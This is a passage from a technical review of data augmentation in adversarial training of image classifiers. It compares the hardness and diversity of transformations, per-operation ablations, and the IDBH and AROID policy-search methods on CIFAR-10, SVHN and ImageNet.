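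The ratio puts very different operations on one scale. The table gives some of the strengths that Li and Spratling matched to their seven levels. A contrast or brightness factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged.

| Level | Hardness | Robust accuracy, augmented images | Rotation | Contrast factor | Brightness factor | Horizontal shift | Side of Cutout patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 45% | 3° | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 pixel | 3 pixels |
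| 3 | 1.34 | 35% | 12° | 0.73 | 0.75 | 4 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 5 | 1.87 | 25% | 19° | 0.62 | 0.65 | 7 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 7 | 3.12 | 15% | 31° | 0.50 | 0.56 | 11 pixels | 18 pixels |

Measuring hardness takes little compute because the same trained network can be used for every candidate, and each new strength requires only an attack on a set of images. Someone with little data should measure it on validation images, and the result will be rough. With 500 images, a hardness of 1.34 has a standard error of about 0.1, so adjacent levels are difficult to tell apart.

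Hardness also depends on the network. Addepalli and colleagues tested several networks on plain and AutoAugmented images, and dividing their robust accuracies gives the ratio for AutoAugment, with the GAMA attack in place of PGD:

| Network | Trained without augmentation | Trained with flips and crops | Trained with AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.36 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1.81 | 1.36 | 1.10 |

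Only the column for networks trained without augmentation measures hardness as defined. In that column, AutoAugment is considerably harder for the smaller network. The other columns show how much training with augmentation reduces the difficulty. Flips and crops alone remove most of it, probably in part because the AutoAugmented test images also include flips and crops.

### Three phases as hardness increases

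Li and Spratling tested 12 transformations one at a time: shear and translation in each direction, rotation, colour, sharpness, brightness, contrast, Solarize, Cutout and Cropshift. Solarize inverts pixel values above a threshold. Cropshift, which they designed, trims a set number of rows and columns from the edges of an image and places the rest at a random position on a black background. They trained the narrow WRN-34-1 at seven levels of hardness, or three for colour and sharpness, and averaged five runs. Each image had a 50% chance of being transformed. To keep diversity constant, they fixed the position of the Cutout patch and the Cropshift window throughout training.

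Robust overfitting generally became milder as hardness increased. The accuracies at the end of training went through roughly three phases:

1. Clean and robust accuracy both rise. Only some transformations had this phase, such as Cropshift at levels 1 and 2.
2. Clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy keeps rising.
3. Both fall, even though robust overfitting continues to shrink.

Li and Spratling explain these phases by treating adversarial training as ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient. For a small $\epsilon$, a first-order approximation of the loss under attack shows the penalty:

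$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \ \approx\ L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

The network has to keep both terms low. While it has spare capacity, more varied images improve both clean and robust accuracy. Once capacity runs short, harder images raise the clean loss $L(x)$ and lower clean accuracy, but robust accuracy can still rise because the network overfits less. If the images get harder still, the network eventually misclassifies so many images without an attack that robust accuracy falls too.

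Whole policies follow the same pattern. The rows below are in order of increasing hardness, and the figures are clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training:

| Augmentation | WRN-34-1 | PreAct ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip and padded crop | 78.96 / 43.84 | 83.99 / 42.46 |
| The same with tuned Cutout | 78.41 / 44.43 | 84.14 / 47.75 |
| The same with AutoAugment and Cutout | 74.93 / 43.28 | 84.04 / 48.71 |
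| The same with TrivialAugment and Cutout | 73.37 / 41.92 | 82.26 / 48.62 |

On the narrow network, robust accuracy peaks with Cutout and then falls along with clean accuracy. On the PreAct ResNet-18, robust accuracy keeps rising up to AutoAugment and is only slightly lower with TrivialAugment.

These results are for final checkpoints, so they include gains that early stopping would also have produced. Cutout's advantage on the narrow network is 0.6 points at the final checkpoints but only 0.1 at the best ones. The range of hardness that improves on an early-stopped baseline is therefore narrower than the three phases suggest.

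### Exceptions: colour and translation

Colour and translation did not follow the phases. At level 3, robust accuracy and robust overfitting both returned abruptly to about their values without augmentation. At that level, the colour operation keeps only a tenth of the original saturation, so the images are nearly grey. Li and Spratling suspect that this loss of colour reduces diversity.

Stronger translation had no consistent effect at any level. The object in a CIFAR-10 photograph is usually near the centre, so a shift mostly replaces background with a black band at one edge. A network has to learn to handle this band, but widening it adds little difficulty.

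Li and Spratling attribute these exceptions to a defect in the measure. Hardness measures how an augmentation affects a network that has never trained on it, but its effect on training depends on how difficult the images remain after the network has seen many of them. A wide black band can cause many errors in a network that has not trained on it and still be easy to learn. Hardness is useful for ruling out extreme strengths and for setting several operations to comparable levels, but the final choice requires training runs.

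### Diversity of type, position and strength

Li and Spratling then varied diversity while keeping hardness roughly constant, in three experiments on the same narrow network.

To test the effect of using more types of transformation, they applied one to each image, chosen at random from a pool of up to ten. As the pool grew, robust overfitting decreased and both accuracies at the end of training rose. The effect was larger at level 3 than at level 1, so variety matters more when the individual transformations are harder.

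To isolate the effect of diversity of position, Cutout was tested with a patch that stayed in one place throughout training and with one that moved, and Cropshift's window was tested in the same way. A 4-by-4 patch fits into a 32-by-32 image in 841 places, all with the same strength, whereas a rotation by a given angle has only two versions, clockwise and anticlockwise. Letting the patch or window move greatly reduced robust overfitting and raised both accuracies at almost every level of hardness.

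The experiments on diversity of strength used level 4 alone, then levels 3 to 5, 2 to 6 and 1 to 7. The average robust accuracy on augmented images is about 30% for each range, so the overall hardness stays at 1.56. Wider ranges clearly raised clean accuracy for almost all the transformations, but they improved robust accuracy significantly only for rotation and for Cutout and Cropshift with fixed positions.

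These figures also come from final checkpoints, so early stopping might have produced some of the same robust gain. The rise in clean accuracy is stronger evidence that the augmentation helps, since early stopping generally does not improve clean accuracy. However, the experiments used PGD, which had already given misleading results for AutoAugment on this network.

The results favour increasing hardness with operations that also add variety as they get stronger. Trimming eight rows and columns with Cropshift can turn one image into well over a thousand different ones, compared with 81 for the usual four-pixel padded crop. Strengthening a colour change or a shear adds hardly any variety. Li and Spratling built this preference into their later policy, IDBH.

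### The best strength depends on the network

Li and Spratling tried 13 sizes of Cutout patch on each of two networks. The best size was 8 by 8 pixels on WRN-34-1 and 20 by 20 on the PreAct ResNet-18, compared with the usual 16 by 16. Part of the patch can hang over the edge of the image, so the two best sizes hide about 5% and 28% of the image on average.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that the larger WRN-28-10 also reached its highest robust accuracy with patches 20 pixels on a side, for both Cutout and CutMix. The best patch size may therefore stop growing once a network has enough capacity.

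The clearest evidence on capacity comes from using CutMix on six networks. Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with weight averaging and compared it with the padded crop. The changes are in percentage points, with robust accuracy under AA+MT:

| Network | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −2.55 | +1.76 |
| ResNet-34 | −1.33 | +2.28 |
| WRN-28-10 | +1.77 | +3.06 |
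| WRN-34-10 | +1.29 | +2.96 |
| WRN-34-20 | +2.00 | +3.56 |
| WRN-70-16 | +1.23 | +2.90 |

The two smallest networks gained robustness but lost clean accuracy, as in the second phase, while the four wide networks improved on both, as in the first phase. Increasing capacity beyond WRN-28-10 did not reliably increase the benefit, even though WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many weights.

Additional data seem to use up the same model capacity as augmentation. With 500,000 extra photographs, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 1.0 point but still raised that of the larger WRN-70-16 by 0.7. A model trained on few images may therefore have capacity to spare. In the RandAugment experiments with ordinary training, however, smaller datasets did best with weaker distortions.

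Another way to weaken a policy is to apply it to fewer images. Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with AutoAugment on half of each batch and only flips and crops on the rest. Robust accuracy was 50.0%, up from 48.1% with AutoAugment on every image. This equalled the baseline, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. On WRN-34-10, the same mixture reached 54.2% robust accuracy, still 1.4 points below the baseline.

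### Testing operations one at a time

Two groups measured the effect of individual operations. Rebuffi and colleagues restricted RandAugment to a single operation, trained a WRN-28-10 at strengths 3 and 5, and compared each result with the median over all 15 operations. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with single operations from AutoAugment and reported robust accuracy under GAMA, which the table compares with their baseline of 50.00%. All figures are differences in percentage points:

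| Operation | Rebuffi and colleagues, strength 3 | Rebuffi and colleagues, strength 5 | Addepalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | −6.84 | −5.18 | not tested |
| Posterize | −0.59 | −4.20 | not tested |
| Solarize | −2.15 | +0.49 | not tested |
| Brightness | +0.98 | +0.59 | −3.58 |
| Contrast | +1.17 | +0.20 | −3.46 |
| Colour | +0.39 | +0.68 | −0.13 |
| Sharpness | −0.39 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
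| Shear, rotation and translation, average | +0.10 | −0.31 | not tested singly |

Invert replaces every pixel value with its opposite, and Posterize reduces the number of distinct values in each colour. Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that these two and Solarize significantly hurt robustness. But they used only 1,024 validation images, so each image counts for 0.1 points and the standard error of a difference is probably around 1.2 points. The evidence is strong against Invert and against Posterize at strength 5, but weak against Solarize, because the harm appeared at only one strength. The small gains for brightness and contrast could easily be chance.

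Removing all three suspect operations raised RandAugment's robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.65% to 86.30%. Rebuffi and colleagues tuned both versions over the same 12 settings and tested them on the full test set, so this comparison is more reliable than the single-operation scores. The shortened list also beat AutoAugment, which reached 55.68%. The shortened list is less diverse, so removing harmful operations mattered more here than keeping variety. Adding CutMix to it raised robust accuracy to 58.09%, compared with 57.50% for CutMix alone.

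The two studies' results differ most clearly for brightness and contrast. Addepalli and colleagues found that each lowered robust accuracy by about 3.5 points, more than the whole AutoAugment policy did. Part of the difference comes from the reference point, since an operation can beat the median operation and still do worse than flips and crops alone. But the rankings also conflict, because brightness and contrast were the worst of four operations in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments and the top two at strength 3 in the other study.

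The hardness scale helps explain the results on ResNet-18. Reducing brightness or contrast by about half reaches level 7, but removing nearly all the colour or sharpness reaches only level 3. Changes to brightness and contrast were also the two operations that did serious damage. The other study used a wider network and fairly low strengths, which would make the same operations less harmful.

Contrast and brightness changes are also a problem because they alter the effective perturbation limit. Halving either one doubles the limit relative to the differences between pixels. Raising either one by a factor of 1.9 makes the usual limit of 8/255 equivalent to only about 4/255, so the network trains against a weaker attack. Nobody has tested whether this causes the loss on ResNet-18. One test would be to scale $\epsilon$ by the same factor as the contrast and see whether the loss disappears.

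The two studies agree more about geometric operations than they seem to. Addepalli and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 48.11% to 48.80% and clean accuracy from 82.54% to 83.70% by dropping shear, rotation and translation from AutoAugment. In the other study, geometric operations did slightly worse on average than brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness at both strengths. These differences are too small to justify a general rule, but both count against assuming that geometric changes are safer. The two ablations also don't support the suggestion in *The Power of Many* (2025) that geometric transformations may guide a network towards robust features more effectively because they move features relative to one another.

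### Must augmentation preserve low-level features?

Rebuffi and colleagues propose that augmentations for adversarial training need to preserve low-level features, meaning local detail such as edges and textures. They developed this hypothesis to explain why CutMix, which pastes in a patch with its local detail intact, beats MixUp, which blends whole images and disturbs that detail everywhere. With weight averaging, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 3.1 points, while MixUp raised it by only 0.9.

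The strengths that worked best fit this explanation. CutMix and Cutout worked best with large patches, which alter the image a great deal, but MixUp did so when it barely altered the image. MixUp draws the proportions of each blend from a beta distribution, and at the best setting, one of the two images contributes less than 5% in nearly 60% of blends. The overall distance from the original image therefore cannot determine whether an augmentation helps.

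The single-operation results support the hypothesis less well. Posterize does destroy fine gradations, but Invert, the most harmful operation, keeps every edge in place at its original size and only reverses its direction. Brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness all change low-level statistics, but in the same ablation they did at least as well as the geometric operations.

Addepalli and colleagues dispute the hypothesis. In their ordinary adversarial training, colour and sharpness changes barely reduced robust accuracy. With a modified training method, even brightness and contrast changes no longer lowered it below the baseline. The loss of robust accuracy therefore depends on how the network learns from the altered images as well as on which features the transformations preserve.

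Preserving local detail is not enough either. CutMix alone reduced the robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 from 50.00% to 41.57%, lower than the 45.07% with MixUp. A PreAct ResNet-18 with a different activation function reached 47.65% with CutMix. Addepalli and colleagues point out that CutMix and MixUp also change the labels, which makes them difficult to use in adversarial training. By contrast, Rebuffi and colleagues measured a 1.8-point gain on a ResNet-18, which shows how much the rest of the training recipe matters.

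The choice of transformation also depends on the kind of image. CutMix gained only 0.5 points on SVHN, where many images contain more than one digit and a pasted patch can easily make the label misleading. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied images that record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands instead of three colours. They found MixUp, Cutout, CutMix and AugMix (which mixes several altered versions of an image) all unsatisfactory for adversarial training. They attributed this to a loss of spatial continuity and chose a version of RandAugment without Posterize, Solarize and Equalize. For an unfamiliar kind of image, the low-level-features hypothesis is a reasonable guide to what to try first, but the choice still needs to be tested.

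### Why ordinary training tolerates harder augmentation

According to Li and Spratling, two earlier studies of ordinary training recommend increasing both diversity and hardness. Their own results agree on diversity but not on hardness. One likely reason is that adversarial training is a harder task, which leaves the model less capacity for heavily altered images.

Lowering an image's contrast does more harm in adversarial training because the perturbation limit stays fixed while the image's signal shrinks. An ordinary network can compensate for low contrast by amplifying its features, with little loss. Under attack, this amplifies the perturbation too, so the network cannot recover the original ratio of signal to attack. This would explain why colour operations that AutoAugment's search favoured for CIFAR-10 can hurt adversarial training.

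In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue for a different criterion: an augmentation should produce some images very close to the original. They prove that if it covers the whole neighbourhood of each image, training favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Flatter minima give a tighter bound on the error when the data changes. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix images and 3.8% of RandAugment images lay within a distance of 0.5 from the original, and both augmentations led to flatter minima in ordinary training. StyleAug, which changes the visual style of the whole image, produced no images that close, and its minima were sharper on two of three measures.

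This would favour including low strengths in a policy, which is consistent with the benefits of strength diversity. It is doubtful how far the theory applies to adversarial training, because the attack already trains the network on images very close to each training image. Applying a large Cutout patch to every image produces few close copies, yet it raised the robust accuracy of the PreAct ResNet-18.

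In their one direct test, Yoo and Yoon added AugMix to adversarial training with a one-step attack on CIFAR-10. The minima became flatter and the error on corrupted images fell from 24.1% to 15.4%, but robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 dropped from 5.4% to 1.6%. Standard adversarial training achieves 40% to 50%, so the baseline was too weak for the result to be conclusive.

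## Searching for a policy that maximises robustness

AutoAugment's search rewarded clean accuracy, but two later methods choose the policy for robustness. IDBH tries 80 policies and keeps the one that gives the most robust network. AROID trains a second network to pick transformations for each image during adversarial training. On the full CIFAR-10, each raised a PreAct ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by more than two points, compared with about one point for AutoAugment.

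### IDBH and Cropshift

Li and Spratling built IDBH, short for "Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness", on their finding that augmentation should be as varied as possible but only moderately hard. Each image passes through four layers in a fixed order, and each layer has its own probability of acting:

1. A horizontal flip.
2. Cropshift, a replacement for the padded crop.
3. One colour or shape operation from a list of nine, which includes brightness, contrast, sharpness, shear and rotation.
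4. Random Erasing, which blanks out a rectangle of random size, shape and position.

The strength of Cropshift is the total number $N$ of rows and columns it removes. With $N = 8$, for example, it might remove three columns and five rows. It divides the columns at random between the left and right edges, and the rows between the top and bottom. It then pastes the remaining 29-by-27 piece at a random position on a black 32-by-32 square.

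A padded crop also trims the image and adds black borders, but a single random choice determines both. If it cuts three columns from the left, it always adds a black band three columns wide on the right. Cropshift chooses the trim and the borders separately, so its outputs vary more. When Li and Spratling replaced Cropshift in IDBH with a retuned padded crop, the robust accuracy of the PreAct ResNet-18 fell from 50.74% to 50.15%. Cropshift therefore accounts for roughly 0.6 points of IDBH's 2.5-point gain on that network.

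### The grid search

Scoring one policy takes a complete adversarial training run, so Li and Spratling cut the search to 80 combinations: eight ranges of Cropshift strength, two versions of the colour and shape list, and five settings for erasing. The colour version uses a colour operation 75% of the time and rotates by at most 10 degrees, while the shape version uses one 40% of the time and rotates by up to 30 degrees. They kept the colour and shape operations fairly mild so that most of the hardness could come from Cropshift.

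The search chose these policies:

| Dataset and network | Flip | Rows and columns removed | List | Share of image erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-1 | half the images | 1–5 | colour | none |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18, weak version | half the images | 1–10 | colour | 2–33%, on half the images |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18, strong version | half the images | 1–10 | colour | 2–33%, on every image |
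| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | never | 1–8 | shape | 2–50%, on every image |

The search chose the mildest policy for the narrow network, as expected from the experiments on hardness. It favoured colour transformations on CIFAR-10 and geometric ones on SVHN, as AutoAugment's search did for ordinary training.

The next table compares the baseline with IDBH, using the strong version for the larger CIFAR-10 networks:

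| Dataset and network | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-1 | 78.37 → 79.07 | 45.11 → 46.15 | 43.84 → 45.65 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 82.50 → 83.96 | 48.21 → 50.74 | 42.46 → 49.99 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.90 → 88.61 | 53.42 → 55.83 | 48.22 → 54.01 |
| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | 90.55 → 93.70 | 47.48 → 54.56 | 40.86 → 54.09 |
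| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 | 46.94 → 50.91 | 20.19 → 21.29 | 13.82 → 19.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the final IDBH network has higher robust accuracy than the early-stopped baseline at every network size, even on the narrow network where AutoAugment did harm. Clean accuracy also rises, so IDBH is not trading it for robustness.

The 7.1-point gain on SVHN is again measured against a baseline with no augmentation. AutoAugment gained almost as much there, so the search for robustness added less than half a point. Li and Spratling reused the CIFAR-10 policy for Tiny ImageNet, without tuning it, and for WRN-34-10. A separate search for each might have done better. On Tiny ImageNet, they tested with a strong version of PGD instead of the full AutoAttack, and the final network is still worse than the early-stopped baseline.

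### How AROID chooses transformations

A grid search gives every image the same policy throughout training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, had already tried changing the policy during ordinary training. They rewarded a policy network for raising the classifier's training loss, so they could score policies while training the classifier itself. On ImageNet, this took about a twelfth of the computation AutoAugment needed. Despite its name, the method aims to improve clean accuracy and doesn't use pixel attacks.

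AROID, by Li and colleagues, adapts this approach to adversarial training. Its name stands for "Adversarial Robustness by Online Instance-wise Data-augmentation". It uses three networks: the target network, which is the classifier being made robust; the policy network; and an affinity network, trained beforehand on unaugmented images without attacks and then left unchanged. Training goes as follows:

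1. For the first five epochs, the target network trains without augmentation, because it is changing too fast for a policy to follow.
2. After that, the policy network looks at each training image and produces four lists of probabilities, for flipping, Cropshift, colour or shape operations, and erasing. Each entry is one operation at one strength, or no change.
3. The program draws one entry from each list, applies the four in order and attacks the resulting image with PGD.
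4. The target network updates its weights on the attacked image, as in ordinary adversarial training.
5. After every $K$ updates of the target network, usually five, the policy network gets one update.

The lists have 2, 16, 108 and 11 entries, so there are about 38,000 possible combinations for each image.

### Vulnerability, Affinity and Diversity

The policy network has three objectives. Let $\hat x$ be the augmented image, $\rho(\hat x)$ its attacked version, and $L_{\text{tgt}}$ and $L_{\text{aft}}$ the losses of the target and affinity networks. Vulnerability measures how much an attack raises the target network's loss on the augmented image:

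$$L_{\text{vul}} = L_{\text{tgt}}(\rho(\hat x)) - L_{\text{tgt}}(\hat x)$$

A policy that raises it gives the target network images that it has not yet learned to defend. Pursued alone, this would favour images so distorted that training on them does harm. Affinity therefore measures how much harder the augmentation makes the image for a network that has never seen augmented images:

$$L_{\text{aft}}^{\text{shift}} = L_{\text{aft}}(\hat x) - L_{\text{aft}}(x)$$

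The two combine into one hardness score, $L_{\text{hrd}} = L_{\text{vul}} - \lambda L_{\text{aft}}^{\text{shift}}$. A larger $\lambda$ produces milder augmentation.

Diversity stops the policy from relying on a few favourite operations. For list $h$, with probability $p_i$ for entry $i$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{div}}^{h} = \frac1C\Big[-\sum_{p_i<l}\log p_i + \sum_{p_j>u}\log p_j\Big]$$

where $C$ is the number of entries outside the limits $l$ and $u$. For convolutional networks, the limits are 0.9 and 4 times the average probability. Cropshift's 16 entries average 6.25% each, so the penalty applies below 5.6% and above 25%. As strict rules, these limits would leave only 10% of the probability for the policy to distribute freely. They are only penalties, however, and the program computes them over a whole batch, so the probabilities for a single image can vary much more.

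The policy network minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[L_{\text{hrd}}(x_i)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_h\big[L_{\text{div}}^{h}\big]$$

with $\beta = 0.8$. Ordinary backpropagation can handle the second term but not the first, because drawing an operation from a list has no gradient. AROID estimates the gradient with REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. For each of the $B$ images in a batch, it draws $T$ combinations of transformations, usually eight, and measures the hardness of each:

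$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{hrd}}\big] \approx \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{4} \nabla_\phi \log p^{h}_{(t)}(x_i)\,\Big[L^{(t)}_{\text{hrd}}(x_i)-\tilde L_{\text{hrd}}(x_i)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the policy network's weights, $p^h_{(t)}$ is the probability of the entry drawn from list $h$ in draw $t$, and $\tilde L_{\text{hrd}}$ is the average hardness over the $T$ draws. Suppose four draws for one image have hardness values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The update makes the first combination more likely, leaves the second alone and makes the other two less likely. Subtracting the average reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its expected direction much.

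### AROID's gains over AutoAugment and IDBH

The journal version of AROID covers seven of the eight settings below. The SVHN result comes from the first version, also by Li and colleagues. All are for the best checkpoint under AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. Gains are in points of robust accuracy:

| Dataset and network | Clean | Robust | Gain over baseline | Gain over AutoAugment | Gain over IDBH |
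|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 84.68 | 50.57 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 88.99 | 55.91 | +3.7 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/4 | 87.34 | 51.25 | +4.5 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 60.17 | 26.56 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 64.44 | 29.75 | +1.8 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | 93.30 | 54.49 | +6.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
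| Imagenette, ViT-B/16, pretrained | 94.88 | 71.32 | +4.9 | +3.7 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 71.62 | 40.40 | +4.2 | +2.6 | not tested |

AROID beats AutoAugment in every setting, though only slightly on SVHN. Its advantage over IDBH is less certain. The two methods perform about the same in the two settings where IDBH had been tuned for the same dataset and network (the first row and SVHN). AROID leads only where IDBH used a policy tuned for a different dataset or network. Li and colleagues give IDBH's tuning as the likely reason for the SVHN result. Tuning the policy for the network being trained seems to matter more than which of the two methods is used.

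AROID also helps with TRADES, where AutoAugment does not. On the PreAct ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 49.10% with baseline augmentation, 48.64% with AutoAugment and 51.33% with AROID. Using the extra computation for a larger network instead was less effective. Networks with over 40% more weights than WRN-34-10 reached at most 52.98% with baseline augmentation, three points below AROID.

### Which parts of AROID matter

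Li and colleagues removed each objective in turn on CIFAR-10 with the PreAct ResNet-18, and also tried drawing uniformly from the same lists with no learning at all:

| Augmentation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Flip and padded crop | 82.50 | 48.21 |
| Uniform draws from AROID's lists | 81.00 | 49.18 |
| AROID without Diversity | 73.88 | 22.47 |
| AROID without Affinity | 82.03 | 49.41 |
| AROID without Vulnerability | 83.50 | 49.95 |
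| AROID | 84.68 | 50.57 |

Without Diversity, training collapsed. The policy put all its probability on a few entries, and REINFORCE could not recover because it learns only from entries it draws. The standard deviation between runs was 18.9 points. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) shows why this is a general risk by proving that any policy that favours transformations according to their loss is less varied than uniform random choice.

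Uniform sampling already provides about 1.0 of AROID's 2.4-point gain. Affinity and Diversity together raise the gain to 1.7, and Vulnerability, the only objective that involves an attack, adds the last 0.6. That 0.6 may be an overestimate, since Vulnerability added 0.2 points in the first version of the ablation. Much of the benefit therefore comes from a varied policy that keeps images recognisable, which also explains why clean accuracy rises.

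The learned policies favoured colour operations such as Equalize and Sharpness and avoided rotation, Solarize and Posterize. They rarely used erasing before epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops and robust overfitting usually begins. The probability of erasing varied a lot from image to image, while the probabilities of flipping and cropping hardly varied. None of the ablations tests a learned policy shared by all images, so it is unclear whether learning a separate policy for each image is worth the added complexity.

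A wider choice of operations can help too. In 400-epoch runs with WRN-34-10, adding CutMix raised AROID's best robust accuracy from 55.56% to 56.44% and its final robust accuracy from 53.33% to 55.83%.

### The cost of the search

Li and colleagues compared search times for CIFAR-10 with the PreAct ResNet-18. AutoAugment's time is for an older, slower type of GPU:

| Method | Search time, GPU hours | Robust accuracy |
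|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 5,000 | 49.20 |
| IDBH | 413 | 50.47 |
| AROID, $K=5$, $T=8$ | 9.5 | 50.57 |
| AROID, $K=20$, $T=8$ | 6.9 | 50.45 |
| AROID, $K=20$, $T=4$ | 6.2 | 50.52 |

The 413 hours cover 80 training runs, or about 5.2 hours each. AROID's times approach that figure as policy updates become less frequent, so they seem to include training the target network. If so, the standard setting takes about 80% longer than plain adversarial training, which is more than the 44% extra computation that Li and colleagues calculate. The fastest setting loses almost no robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is a point lower.

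The 9.5 hours do not include tuning $\lambda$. The best value was 0.3 for this network, 0.2 for the same network on CIFAR-100, 0.6 with TRADES and 0.7 on ImageNet. Trying five values would take nearly 50 hours, still about an eighth of what IDBH takes.

### Automated policies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on automated augmentation has mostly taken other approaches. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) scores each image's complexity and adjusts its augmentation to match, without a search. *Ctrl-A* (2026) adjusts the policy during training, and *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) uses a language model to design new transformations instead of choosing from a fixed list. All three were developed for ordinary training. AROID's results suggest that such methods would need a check on hardness to suit adversarial training.

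*The Power of Many* tries to replace adversarial training. It trains a generator to produce perturbations that fool a classifier whose weights are re-randomised every epoch, then freezes the generator and uses it for augmentation. A WRN-34-10 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 92.29% clean accuracy and 48.83% under PGD. The PGD figure is doubtful because the published comparison does not include AutoAttack. In addition, softening the labels alone, with no adversarial training, raised an AutoAugment network's accuracy under a one-step attack from 6.11% to 41.50%. A jump that large suggests that the soft labels made the attack fail without making the network robust.

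*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) uses IDBH to decide which images to attack, but does not search for a policy. For each image, it divides the change in the network's scores between the original and its IDBH version by the distance between the two images. It then attacks only the 20% or 30% of each batch with the highest ratios, which saves computation. On CIFAR-10, attacking 20% gave 38.49% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, against 36.09% for attacking every image. However, the same type of network usually exceeds 45% even under AutoAttack, so the paper's baseline was undertrained or poorly tuned.

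### Searching with few images

No published work tests IDBH or AROID on a reduced training set. With few images, the search needs less compute, but choosing reliably between its results is harder. At a fixed number of epochs, IDBH's 80 runs would take about 40 GPU hours on 5,000 images instead of 413.

Suppose the policies' true robust accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and each policy is scored on 500 validation images. If any two networks disagree on 15% of the images, each score has a random error of about 1.2 points. The highest-scoring of the 80 policies would then score about 3.5 points above the average, but its true accuracy would be only 1.1 points above average, compared with 1.9 for a perfect choice. Trying only ten policies would still gain about 0.7 points with an eighth of the computation, so a short list of sensible candidates is a better use of computation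 than a full grid.

AROID learns its policy from the training losses, so the policy needs no validation images, but $\lambda$ and the stopping point still have to be chosen. Li and colleagues chose their checkpoints by running PGD on the test images, which would not be fair in an evaluation on a small dataset. Stopping early matters less with AROID. On CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 dropped only 0.9 points by the end of training, compared with 5.6 for the baseline. But doubling the training to 400 epochs increased AROID's drop to 2.2 points, and small datasets often need many more epochs.

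The policy could also overfit the few training images. A smaller policy network should be less likely to memorise them, and one with 0.08 million weights gave 50.25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly as much as the standard network with 11 million. The affinity network learns from the same images without augmentation, so it would probably fail on even mild distortions. Affinity would then overstate how far an augmentation moves an image, making the policy too cautious unless $\lambda$ were lowered.

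The policy may also receive too few updates to learn anything. Training on 5,000 images for a fixed 200 epochs gives about 1,500 policy updates, a tenth of the number on the full CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, where training lasted only 40 epochs, Li and colleagues raised the policy network's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 to compensate.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* that a per-image policy network can at least be trained on a small collection, in this case 561 field photographs. They added a penalty for damaging an image's structure. Their detector's average precision rose by 0.9 points to 91.6%. But the photographs contained more than 55,000 labelled seedlings, and the aim was robustness to uneven lighting, not to an attacker.

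A safer option for a small dataset is to borrow a policy learned on a larger one. Li and colleagues saved AROID's policy network at every epoch of a CIFAR-10 run and used the copies to train a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy was 29.67%, against 29.75% with a policy learned on CIFAR-100 itself. Transferring a policy from a PreAct ResNet-18 to a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Borrowing adds almost no computation, and only the choice between a few ready-made policies can overfit. However, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are very similar, and both have 50,000 training images. A borrowed policy may be too strong for a much smaller set, so the weak and strong versions of IDBH are worth comparing on the validation images before using either.

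## Changes to training that make strong augmentation useful

An augmentation policy that lowers robust accuracy under one training method can raise it under another. Three changes to adversarial training have allowed strong augmentation to improve robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues average the network's weights over time, Addepalli and colleagues give strongly augmented images their own normalisation layers, and Tack and colleagues add a loss term that compares two augmented copies of each image.

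### Weight averaging

Ordinary training keeps only the latest weights $\theta$. Weight averaging keeps a second set, $\theta'$, and moves it slightly towards $\theta$ after every update:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

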